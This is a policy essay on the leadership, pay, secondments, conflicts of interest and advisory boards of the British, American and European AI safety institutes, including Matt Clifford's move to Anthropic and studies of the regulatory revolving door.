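In June 2026, AISI looked for a new director in the ordinary way, through an advert. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* stated that the competition would be fair and open, and offered a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. The director would run policy, national security and operations, alongside a chief research officer of equal rank who leads on science. Applicants had to show that they could build relationships "across government, industry and academia". The advert mentions public trust once, as something to maintain while securing the cooperation of AI developers. Applicants didn't need experience of consulting the public or of working with charities or trade unions.

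Adam Beaumont, a former GCHQ official, had taken over from Oliver Ilott as AISI's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as a sign of AISI's focus on national security. Ilott had by then become director general for AI in the parent department, and he hosted the information session for people who wanted the AISI director's job.

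UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported in August 2026 that Henry de Zoete would be director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, while Beaumont went back to GCHQ. De Zoete had advised the government on AI for years and helped set up AISI. He had also founded Look After My Bills, a start-up that switched households to cheaper energy suppliers. Burnikell had spent about a decade in government departments. By the end of November, he and de Zoete were both using the title of director.

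The technical leadership changed too. Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the end of September. The Cabinet Office cited personal circumstances. She became vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. By November, AISI's careers page described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist. Three of the five leaders named on the AI Security Institute's *About* page in mid-year, Beaumont, Leung and Irving, had left the posts listed there.

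The charge that people from the AI companies run AISI was stronger in the summer than in the winter. In June, at least two of the five leaders had worked for a frontier developer. The two directors who now write to the Prime Minister come from government and a consumer start-up. Former company staff may well still have much influence over the science, however, and Leung is still vice-chair.

### The American, European and Japanese bodies

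The Commerce Department named the American institute's first seven leaders in February and April 2024, and four of them came from government. Kelly, the director, had been a White House economic adviser. One of the others came from NIST, one from another part of the Commerce Department, and one from the White House science office. Two more leaders came from universities, including a political theorist at Stanford. Only Paul Christiano had worked at a frontier developer, and he had since founded a non-profit research centre.

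The staff of a new American agency are easy to remove. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that probation applies to newly hired officials, not to those accused of misconduct, and that they have far less protection than their colleagues. On the first day of the Trump administration in 2025, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing employees who were on probation. The US AI Safety Institute was barely a year old, so the suggestion must have covered a large part of its staff.

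In April 2026, CAISI lost its new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, within days. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Fall, who had once run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

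Arvind Raman has been acting director since then. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) describes his career at Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering and researched atomic force microscopes and human biomechanics. He is also the director of NIST, so he works only part of his time for CAISI. Two of the three people chosen to lead CAISI in 2026 had careers in public science, and the third, who came from the AI companies, barely started the job.

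Less is public about the staff under them. ABC News calls the centre "tiny" and says people have been leaving. In March, NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that CAISI's five areas of work included spreading AI through the American economy and tracking competition with China. Those tasks need economists and foreign policy analysts at least as much as they need people who can break a model's safeguards.

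The EU AI Office has a different mix of staff because it enforces a law. When the European Commission set out the Office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. The Office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, is an economist who had worked at the European Commission since the 1990s.

The first head of Japan's institute, Akiko Murakami, came from industry. She had been in charge of data at Sompo Japan, a large insurer, after a long career at IBM. But an insurer mostly buys AI systems, and it loses money if they fail. A simple count of staff from industry would include Murakami, but people who worry that AI developers have captured the institutes probably don't have someone like her in mind.

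### Pay and headcount

AISI pays technical staff far more than most British workers earn but far less than an AI company would. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. Even the lowest is well above the roughly £39,000 that the typical full-time employee in Britain earned in 2025. Each salary combines an ordinary civil service base with a technical allowance. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395.

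The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that many of AISI's workers gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some called their time in government a "tour of duty". The article doesn't give a number, but AISI's highest salary would be a small fraction of such a package.

People will accept such a pay cut if they care a great deal about the work or already have enough money. AISI openly looks for the first group, and its careers page says that "mission-first owners" do well there. Accepting the cut is evidence against the crudest theory of capture, in which staff serve the companies for money, since the surest way to get that money was to stay at the companies. But it somewhat strengthens the worry about an expert network, because someone who gives up that much money to work on the dangers of advanced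 AI probably thought those dangers were very serious before joining.

The institutes are also small. AISI has about 200 staff, according to its advert for a director, while OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. If each employee cost $250,000 with overheads, which is only a guess, CAISI's budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

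### Whether testers have to come from the companies

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay as one of AISI's successes. Its evidence is the Civil Service Commission's own account of the hiring scheme, which includes a testimonial from Leung, so it isn't exactly independent. But the tests AISI has carried out suggest that it has hired capable people.

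Institutes have reason to hire from the companies because an unskilled tester makes a model look safer than it is. If the tester can't get the model to help with a cyber-attack, a more skilful criminal still might. People learn how to get the most out of a model largely by working with the newest ones, and until recently nearly all of that work took place inside the companies. The Star reports that AISI's researchers aren't told how developers train their leading models. A colleague who has trained such models can at least make an informed guess about what is missing. This experience seems the best reason to have some former company staff, because general scientific ability can't replace it.

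The argument doesn't show that most testers need to have worked for a developer. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses), joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

AISI's advert for the biological models post supports the same conclusion. AISI requires hands-on experience with AI models for biology, solid programming skills and a good grasp of molecular biology. It lists experience at a frontier AI company only as an optional extra, alongside experience at universities, public health bodies and the Ministry of Defence. The existing team on chemical and biological risks includes virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists, specialists the AI companies also had to hire from elsewhere.

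In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives another reason for people to move from the companies to government. He argues that coordination is important and under-resourced. A government body can bring competing companies together in a way that none of them could alone, and someone who has worked at several of them is well placed to help. Kwak's work on bank regulators suggests a drawback, since the friendships that make coordination easier could also make it harder to doubt what a former colleague says.

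All of these arguments concern how to test a model. They don't show that technical staff should decide what to test, yet at AISI technical staff make some of those decisions. The new scientist's duties in the August advert are to "determine which new models, methods or capabilities AISI should investigate" and to help shape the team's research agenda. AISI also promises recruits the "freedom to pursue research bets". Some of this is unavoidable, because a minister can't know which protein-design model deserves attention. But it means that staff backgrounds can influence the institute's priorities without anyone outside having decided on them.

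### Which disciplines and groups are missing

AISI's expertise extends beyond software engineering. Its Human Influence team studies manipulation, flattery and people's emotional relationships with chatbots. According to adverts copied by the job site Jobs Radar, the team uses methods from cognitive science and computational social science, and its technical staff come from universities and frontier AI companies. Two of the 15 posts in the 2025 table also concern effects on society, but none of the 15 job titles mentions law, economics, education or employment. A data scientist who studies job losses knows different things from a union official who negotiates over them.

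AISI accepts the idea of descriptive representation, at least in its application form. There it tells applicants that the government delivers better services "when our workforce reflects the full range of backgrounds and experiences" in society, and asks about their own backgrounds to monitor how inclusive the selection is. The Commission's tables don't include this information, so they can't show whether AISI's staff resemble the public in sex, class, ethnicity or region. Totals from the application forms could show this without identifying anyone.

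The hiring rules exclude some candidates for reasons that have little to do with skill. The biological models post requires three days a week in London and the highest level of security vetting, for which candidates typically need about ten years' residence in Britain. A virologist who moved to Britain six years ago would probably not qualify. For technical jobs that don't need such vetting, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, so some of the people who test models on behalf of the British public can't vote in British general elections. Its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's stricter nationality rules.

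Each of these rules has a sensible purpose, and Pitkin's objection applies to all of them, since a tester with the same background as the average voter might still choose the same tests. The people most likely to be absent are those on ordinary incomes who encounter AI when an employer, a school or a benefits office uses it on them. They would be of little help in breaking a chatbot's safeguards, but they might well have views on which of its failures AISI should look for first.

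## Secondments, career moves and conflicts of interest

The 15 AISI specialists in the 2025 record have 24-month contracts, during which they work only for the government. Unless AISI renews their contracts, they will all need new jobs by the end of 2027, and AI companies can offer higher pay than nearly every other employer. People on secondment are still employed by another organisation, and some fellows get their pay from a donor. All of them may work together for a year or two, but they depend on different organisations for their salaries and their next jobs.

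| Arrangement | Employer during the posting | Who pays | Documented examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secondment | The home organisation | The home organisation, often with a refund from the government | Law-firm lawyers at the UK competition regulator |
| Temporary contract | The government | The government | AISI's 15 specialists |
| Funded fellowship | Varies by scheme | A company, charity or other donor | AI fellows in Congress and in a UK department |

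### Secondments to the British government

DSIT, AISI's parent department until July, offered in its 2026 fellowship brochure to reimburse employers for a secondee's time up to the equivalent civil service salary. An AI company that lent an engineer on those terms would have to cover the rest of the engineer's pay, in effect subsidising the government.

The Civil Service Commission's 2025 table includes 12 lawyers from law firms, all seconded to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, for five to eight months. Firms with competition lawyers also defend companies against the CMA, so the regulator evidently thinks the expertise is worth a conflict of interest that it has to manage. Another secondee joined the Government Digital Service through a scheme that brings private-sector technologists into departments.

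There appears to be no published case of a frontier developer lending an employee to AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office. The evidence on AISI is incomplete because the Commission's table leaves out anyone below the pay threshold. The one clear secondee to AISI, Asiya Khan, came from the University of Plymouth. Khan joined a government team working on AI risks, moved to AISI in a reorganisation, and worked part-time on ways to measure harms from AI.

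Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) can work closely with a company's staff without anyone changing employer. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces shared data, joint publications and "dedicated work between our teams", but doesn't mention secondments.

According to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, the outside organisations that lent people to DSIT included the Tony Blair Institute and Faculty, a British AI consultancy. Faculty's secondee, a mid-level employee, spent four months in the department from October 2024. openDemocracy (2026) also found that Faculty had lent someone to Peter Kyle for one day a week during that year's election campaign, before he became technology secretary. Labour valued this help at £36,000. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5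 million, but they came from the education and housing departments, which makes a connection with the secondment less likely.

The Tony Blair Institute paid for its adviser Tom Westgarth to spend 11 months in DSIT, where he worked on the government's plan for spreading AI through the economy. It also hired Laura Gilbert, who had led a technical AI team in government. She then returned to the department for four months to hand over to her replacement. openDemocracy reported that the Tony Blair Institute had seconded her, but Gilbert said the Ellison Institute of Technology had. Larry Ellison, a founder of Oracle, has funded both institutes. The government replied that it would "make no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry.

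None of these people worked at AISI, and neither think tank builds frontier models. The cases matter here mainly because the same department set AISI's budget and advised ministers on whether AI companies needed binding rules.

DSIT's own fellowship scheme was more open about its links with industry. In *DSIT opportunities* (2025), techUK, the trade body for technology companies, advertised 25 part-time places and told employers that their staff would return with new "insights, connections, and strategic experience". DSIT's list of placements (2025) included eight on AI, none of them at AISI. One technology placement was in the team that coordinated the government's dealings with big tech companies. That team said it championed the sector's interests "within and outside the government".

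The 2026 round again had eight AI placements and none at AISI, though two of the fellows would work with it, on jobs and on preparing for AI risks. Applicants needed a tie to techUK or one of eight learned or professional societies, so a trade union researcher or a consumer advocate would usually have been ineligible. But for copyright, where AI companies and artists openly disagree, DSIT asked for one adviser who knew AI and another from the creative industries. It could have paired advisers this way on other subjects, such as a developer's engineer and a union official on automation.

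A company can also pay for a fellow without lending one of its own employees. The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) invited researchers to spend 12 months inside DSIT building AI tools for the government. Meta, which at the time gave away its Llama models, funded the scheme with a $1 million grant. The fellows would not be testing Meta's models, so the obvious benefit to Meta was that more officials might get used to open models like its own.

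### American exchanges and privately funded fellows

American law makes it harder for a company to lend staff to an agency. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from state governments, universities and some non-profits, normally for up to two years, but not from for-profit companies. A 2002 law allowed agencies to exchange information-technology staff with companies, but their authority to start new exchanges expired after five years. It is also a crime for an outsider to supplement a federal employee's salary in return for government work.

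Company employees can still work inside government. NIST has long hosted guest researchers in its laboratories, including some whose employers keep paying them. In December 2025 the government's personnel office announced Tech Force, a scheme to bring in about 1,000 technologists for up to two years. Experienced staff at partner companies, which include OpenAI, Google and xAI, can take leave to join. There is no public sign that either programme has placed an AI developer's employee at CAISI.

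The 1970 law blocks direct ties to companies better than indirect ones. CAISI could not use it to borrow a researcher from Anthropic, but it could borrow one from a non-profit that depends on grants from an Anthropic investor.

Grants of that kind caused a public argument in Washington in October 2023, a few weeks before the US institute was set up. Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and in departments such as Defense and Homeland Security. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Critics said the fellows drew attention from present harms, such as biased software, to distant catastrophes. They also suspected that licensing powerful models, which people in the same network favoured,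 would protect the leading companies. Horizon answered that it did not tell fellows what to advise.

Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Senate offices. The companies paid through the association, a respected scientific society that has sent fellows to Congress since the 1970s.

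Both sets of fellows filled a gap, because few congressional staff knew much about AI. But the donors had already decided which subject would get the extra advisers, and no one seems to have paid for similar fellows from trade unions or patients' groups. However, the evidence concerns Congress and large departments, and neither report showed that a donor had placed a fellow in the US institute.

Government can also move the institute's staff without involving any company. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from CAISI, as the institute is now called. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

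### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

The best-documented British case concerns a public body separate from AISI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk scientific research, some of it on AI, and does not test models for the government. Its founding chair, the technology investor Matt Clifford, had helped to set up the taskforce that became AISI. He was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser until June 2025, when he stepped down and Jade Leung succeeded him (Data Centre Review, *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025).

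Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to work for Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald, to the chair of the Commons science committee (McDonald, 2026). McDonald wrote that they assessed whether Clifford could stay at ARIA and agreed conditions with him in August. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop ARIA's information from being used to the company's advantage. The department's most senior official approved the arrangement.

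Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic became public on 2 September. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, describes the job as managing director of international affairs, responsible for dealing with governments outside North America. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it "a global lobbying role". In her letter, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government had assessed the conflict and whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to solve.

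Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes his explanation that he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. McDonald agreed that he would stay as interim chair until 6 November while the department looked for a successor, on stricter conditions:

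- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during this period.
- Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might influence the wider AI sector in a way that especially helped Anthropic.
- He could not use the chair to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
- He had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties at ARIA.
- ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

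The ban on partnerships kept ARIA from working with a leading AI company for two months because of its chair's other job. The restriction on sector-wide decisions was also hard to apply. A grant for research on AI chips might help every developer, and someone would have to judge whether it helped Anthropic more than the rest. Clifford had also chaired ARIA for four years, and recusal could not make him forget which British start-ups ARIA thought promising, even if he never passed that knowledge on.

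Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group on AI and work, argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that holding both posts had always been "completely untenable". His article says Clifford would stay for six months, but the minister's letter says two. Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign.

McDonald's letter does not answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal. The minister called the safeguards comprehensive but also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process. The letter contains no evidence that ARIA ever favoured Anthropic. The timing stands out because officials had known about the job for five weeks and had found a way for Clifford to keep both roles, but he gave up the chair within days of the public finding out.

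### Other moves between governments and companies

Clifford joined at least two other former senior British government figures at Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid senior adviser there in the autumn of 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted such jobs, set out its terms in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). While in office, Sunak had met Anthropic once, at a meeting with several companies, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. ACOBA therefore did not think the job could reasonably look like a reward.

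ACOBA still worried that Sunak might appear to give Anthropic unfair access to the government. It told him not to lobby the government or start any contact with it on Anthropic's behalf, not to advise on government contracts, and to limit his work to strategy, economics and geopolitics. He said he would give the pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. The limits ran for two years from when he left office in July 2024, so they expired in July 2026. ACOBA wrote its advice 14 months into that period. The duty not to use privileged information has no end date.

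Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, is now Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He left government at the same time as Sunak, so any standard two-year ban on lobbying would also have ended by July. On 13 October he gave evidence for Anthropic at a hearing listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). An hour later Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street, gave evidence as director of AISI. This is the kind of relationship Kwak had in mind when he wrote about bank regulators, although former colleagues can still disagree.

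Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, appeared at the same hearing for Resolution, a research organisation he had co-founded. He moved from Google DeepMind to AISI and then to a non-profit, so the usual concern about officials leaving for lucrative industry jobs does not fit his career. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left to return to California for family reasons and would continue to advise AISI. That role could create a conflict of interest, since AISI funds outside research on alignment, which Resolution studies. Irving would need to stay out of any decision on a grant that Resolution or its rivals might want.

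Irving also admits that when he left DeepMind he believed most useful safety research had to happen inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". His account supports Kwak's theory because it describes an honest belief that came from working in one place. It suggests that such a belief can fade after a few years elsewhere.

Elizabeth Kelly oversaw the US institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before leaving in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). She now runs Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Nothing public suggests that the agreement with Anthropic was a favour, and OpenAI signed one at the same time. But when an official negotiates with a company and later joins it, doubts about their agreement are hard to settle. Dean Ball, whose plan for private AI certifiers would reduce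 the government's role, moved from advising the White House to OpenAI.

Collin Burns moved the other way, from industry to government, and lost his new job. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him as CAISI's director after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided "to move in a different direction". If the Post is right, past work for a developer can count against someone as well as for them, depending on the developer's standing with the president.

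Doug Gurr's appointment is less closely connected to the institutes but often comes up in the same arguments. He ran Amazon's British business until 2020. In January 2025, ministers pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) because they wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and they made Gurr interim chair. The CMA had looked into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 and concluded that neither qualified for a merger investigation, but Gurr can't have influenced those decisions because he hadn't yet arrived. His appointment is better evidence of what ministers wanted from the CMA than of anything Amazon did.

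### Ian Hogarth's shares and other investments

AISI's first chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested in Anthropic before he took the job in June 2023. The Star reports that he sold the stake after joining, and DSIT's official register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, last updated in February 2025, confirms this. It states that he also sold his shares in Faculty and in Conjecture and Lakera, two AI safety and security companies. He kept a holding in Stability AI, which makes image generators, under an arrangement that prevents him from personally gaining from it.

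According to the register, Hogarth sold his shares at their value on the date he became chair, not on the date of sale, so he could not profit from anything that happened to the companies in between. This was a large sacrifice, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, possibly $900 billion, or 225 times as much. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage and that it "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

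AISI's chair remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies within AISI's scope. He also promised not to share confidential information with his outside interests and to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had invested in. The public record on him is fairly good, and it contradicts any claim that he was running AISI while profiting from Anthropic.

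Much less is public about the staff. People who leave AI companies often keep shares in them, and there seems to be no public register of what AISI's engineers own. British civil servants must declare relevant interests to their department, but outsiders can't check how AISI handles those declarations. If AISI published each year how many testers hold shares in a developer, and how many of them it has kept away from that developer's models, outsiders could check much of this without anyone being named.

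US federal employees commit a crime if they work on a matter that would directly affect their own investments, unless an exemption or waiver applies. New officials must also normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year. A tester who moved from OpenAI to CAISI could start on Anthropic's models at once but would usually have to wait before testing OpenAI's. The wait protects against favouritism, but it keeps testers away from the models they understand best.

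### What studies of other industries found

Researchers have studied the revolving door mostly in finance and patents, where they can match officials' decisions with their later employers. The results conflict. An official who wants a job might either go easy on possible employers or be strict with them to demonstrate skill.

In a 2018 study, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The extra patents also tended to be of lower quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues reported in 2016 that credit rating analysts similarly inflated their future employers' ratings shortly before changing jobs.

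Ed deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite in 2015. They followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients in such cases had generally been more aggressive at the SEC, which suggests they were building or displaying their skills. The exceptions included lawyers based in Washington, who showed some signs of leniency. Elisabeth Kempf's 2020 study of the rating agency Moody's also found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts.

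The difference may come from who can see the work. SEC lawyers argue in court against firms that might later hire them, and those firms notice which lawyers are good. Patent examiners make many small decisions that hardly anyone else checks, so a generous decision is unlikely to damage an examiner's reputation.

Work at an AI institute has both features. A red-teamer who breaks a developer's safeguards in six hours has given that developer a good reason to hire them, which should encourage toughness. But someone at the institute also decides how alarming the summary should sound, whether to publish it, and whether the company's fix is good enough. Those decisions are more like the examiner's, so the risk of leniency is greater there. Nobody appears to have done such a study of the AI institutes, which are too young and publish too few of their decisions.

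Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, evidently because clients had been paying for the connection as well as the expertise. This is relevant to the hiring of Sunak, Booth-Smith and Clifford, whose value to Anthropic does not lie in testing models. By that logic, Sunak's and Booth-Smith's contacts lost some of their value when the Conservatives lost power in 2024, while Clifford, who went on to advise the Labour government, had more recent contacts.

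### Rules on leaving office

In October 2025, soon after ACOBA had dealt with Sunak, the British government abolished it and divided its work. The Prime Minister's independent adviser on standards now considers the jobs that former ministers take, and the Civil Service Commission considers those of the most senior officials and political advisers. Departments decide about everyone else and, depending on the person's rank and work, can impose a waiting period, a ban on lobbying or limits on the new role, for up to two years.

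The government, rather than an outside watchdog, would normally decide what a departing AISI engineer may do next. The rules are not set out in statute. Ministers who seriously break them may have to repay their severance money, but a company that hires someone too soon faces no fine.

The main American law lets former officials take any job, but it permanently bars them from contacting the government on someone else's behalf about a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Former officials can still advise a new employer behind the scenes. President Biden issued an order requiring stricter promises from his political appointees, and President Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office.

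The EU's staff rules are stricter on paper. For two years after leaving, a European Commission official must tell the Commission about any new job. If the job relates to the official's last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests, the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions. For a year after leaving, senior officials normally may not lobby their old colleagues on matters they had handled. The Commission could therefore forbid an AI Office lawyer from joining a company under investigation, while an American official in the same position would not face such a refusal.

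All of these systems concentrate on lobbying, so they suit cases like Sunak's and Booth-Smith's better than a tester's. A developer that hires someone from AISI's red team could gain more from knowing which unpublished tests its next model will face, or how a rival's model performed, than from that person's contacts. Confidentiality duties cover this information, but a breach would happen inside the company, where the government is unlikely to notice it.

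Darling wants a legal cooling-off period for people who move from making policy to the companies affected by it. The case seems strong for ministers and senior advisers, because they have other ways to earn a living and their contacts lose value with time. A long unpaid ban would mostly discourage engineers from joining AISI on 24-month contracts. The government could instead pay them to wait before joining a developer. Six months' salary for someone at the top of AISI's scale is about £72,500, so even if ten such people left for developers every year, the cost would be close to 1% of AISI's budget.

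## Advisory boards: who has a seat

Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic was a problem for ARIA partly because the agency's board decides how to spend money. Most outsiders who hold a formal seat near an AI institute have less power. Some can comment on a plan before officials settle it, though officials may ignore the comment. Others are only briefed once the plan is finished. A list of members doesn't distinguish these roles, so a trade union that appears there might vote, advise or only receive briefings. Minutes would show which, but few of the bodies around the institutes publish any.

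| Body | Who appoints it | What members can do | What is public | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's advisory board | British government | Advise AISI | Seven names in 2023, one on AISI's website in 2026 | Listed in mid-2026 |
| Alignment Project advisers (UK) | AISI | Guide the research focus, without choosing grants | Names and main posts | Listed in 2026 |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST, from applicants | Contribute research and comments | List of members | Active in March 2025, unclear since |
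| AI Safety and Security Board (US) | Homeland security secretary | Advise the secretary | Names and a set of guidelines | Ended in January 2025 |
| Scientific panel (EU) | European Commission | Advise, and send formal warnings about models | Declarations of interests, by law | Active |
| Advisory forum (EU) | European Commission | Advise | An annual report, by law | Required by law, membership unclear |
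| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group (Canada) | Canadian government | Advise on risks and research | Names | Active |
| Scientific panel on AI (UN) | General Assembly | Write an annual assessment | Names and main posts | Active until at least 2029 |

### AISI's advisory board

The taskforce that became AISI named seven outside advisers in September 2023. Three held national security posts: the director of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Paul Christiano, who joined the US institute the following year. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the umbrella body for Britain's medical royal colleges, and Clifford.

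None of the board's seven members worked for a frontier developer at the time, but they were far from a cross-section of the public. Stokes-Lampard was the only member from outside security and technology, and she was there as a senior doctor rather than as a representative of patients.

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute described the board in one line, as "national security and machine learning leaders such as Yoshua Bengio", and named no other members. It appears to have published no minutes or terms of reference for the board, and the only detailed declaration of interests is for Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute itself. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the board has ever changed a testing plan or only hears the results.

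Some secrecy is reasonable when advisers discuss how a model might help someone build a weapon, but that risk is a weaker reason to withhold their names and interests. The government's code of practice for scientific advisory committees, which isn't law, encourages them to publish both interests and minutes. Early in the Covid pandemic, the government also withheld the membership of SAGE, its scientific advisory group for emergencies. It released most of the names in May 2020 after criticism, and SAGE continued to advise.

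### The American consortium

The US institute took in far more organisations. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* describes the consortium the institute launched in February 2024 as having more than 200 members, including universities, unions and non-profits. Among those that joined were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions. NIST accepted organisations that could contribute expertise, products, data or models, and each signed a research agreement with the agency.

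On paper, this was the broadest participation any institute has offered. But an organisation with a laboratory can contribute much more to a working group on testing than a union with one technology specialist, and a body of 200 members can't really make decisions. NIST kept control of the agenda. Wired reported in March 2025 that the agency had sent members a revised agreement that removed references to AI safety and fairness and added requests for work on reducing "ideological bias" and on economic competitiveness. The members had not voted for the change, so they look more like contractors than representatives. It is unclear whether the consortium still meets.

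### The Homeland Security board

The clearest seat count comes from the AI Safety and Security Board, which no longer exists and was separate from the US institute. The US Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to the board in April 2024 to advise on protecting power, transport, water and other essential services from failures and attacks involving AI. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* described the board as "made up of business leaders", but they held a little over half the seats.

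| Sector | Members | Seats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company executives | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Cisco, Adobe, Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman | 13 |
| Public officials | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the White House science adviser | 3 |
| Academics | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University | 1 |
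| Civil society | Heads of two civil rights groups, a digital rights group and a non-profit that tests AI, and a scholar at the Brookings Institution | 5 |

A few of these seats could be classified differently. Brookings is a research institute, so its scholar might count as an academic, and Li might count as industry because she founded an AI company that same year. Companies still hold 13 or 14 of the 22 seats on any reasonable count.

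Ten of the 13 executives ran companies that sold AI, chips, software or computing, and the other three ran an airline, an oil company and an arms manufacturer. None came from a hospital, a water company or an electricity company, although the board was supposed to help protect such services. Nobody represented a trade union. The governor and the mayor were the only members who held elected office.

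Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, defended the choice of members by saying that the developers had experience and great power over how AI would develop. Those are good reasons to listen to them, but they don't explain why companies needed a majority. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, told ITPro that developers of closed models had an incentive to recommend against open models "for 'safety reasons'" when this would help their own businesses. Meta, then the best-known American developer of open models, had no seat because Mayorkas had excluded social media companies.

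The board's main product, released in November 2024, was a set of voluntary guidelines that divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, operators of essential services, civil society and governments. Because they were voluntary, the guidelines could not have driven open models off the market, so Thacker's fear did not come true in that form. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had created the board. The same day, the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the companies' 13 seats on the board.

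### The American rule on balance

One standard for judging such a board is the U.S. Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires the membership of committees that advise the federal government to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. It also requires safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. Committees under the Act must normally announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes.

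Balance under the Act depends on the committee's purpose, so each sector need not have the same number of seats. A board on airline safety can reasonably include many people from airlines. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the balance rule. In 1989, three appeals judges wrote three different opinions in a case about a food safety committee that consumer groups considered unbalanced. In 2020, however, a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act because every member came from law enforcement.

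The Homeland Security board was better balanced than that commission. The rule may not have applied to the board, because President Biden ordered the department to set it up under a law that lets the secretary exempt committees from the 1972 Act.

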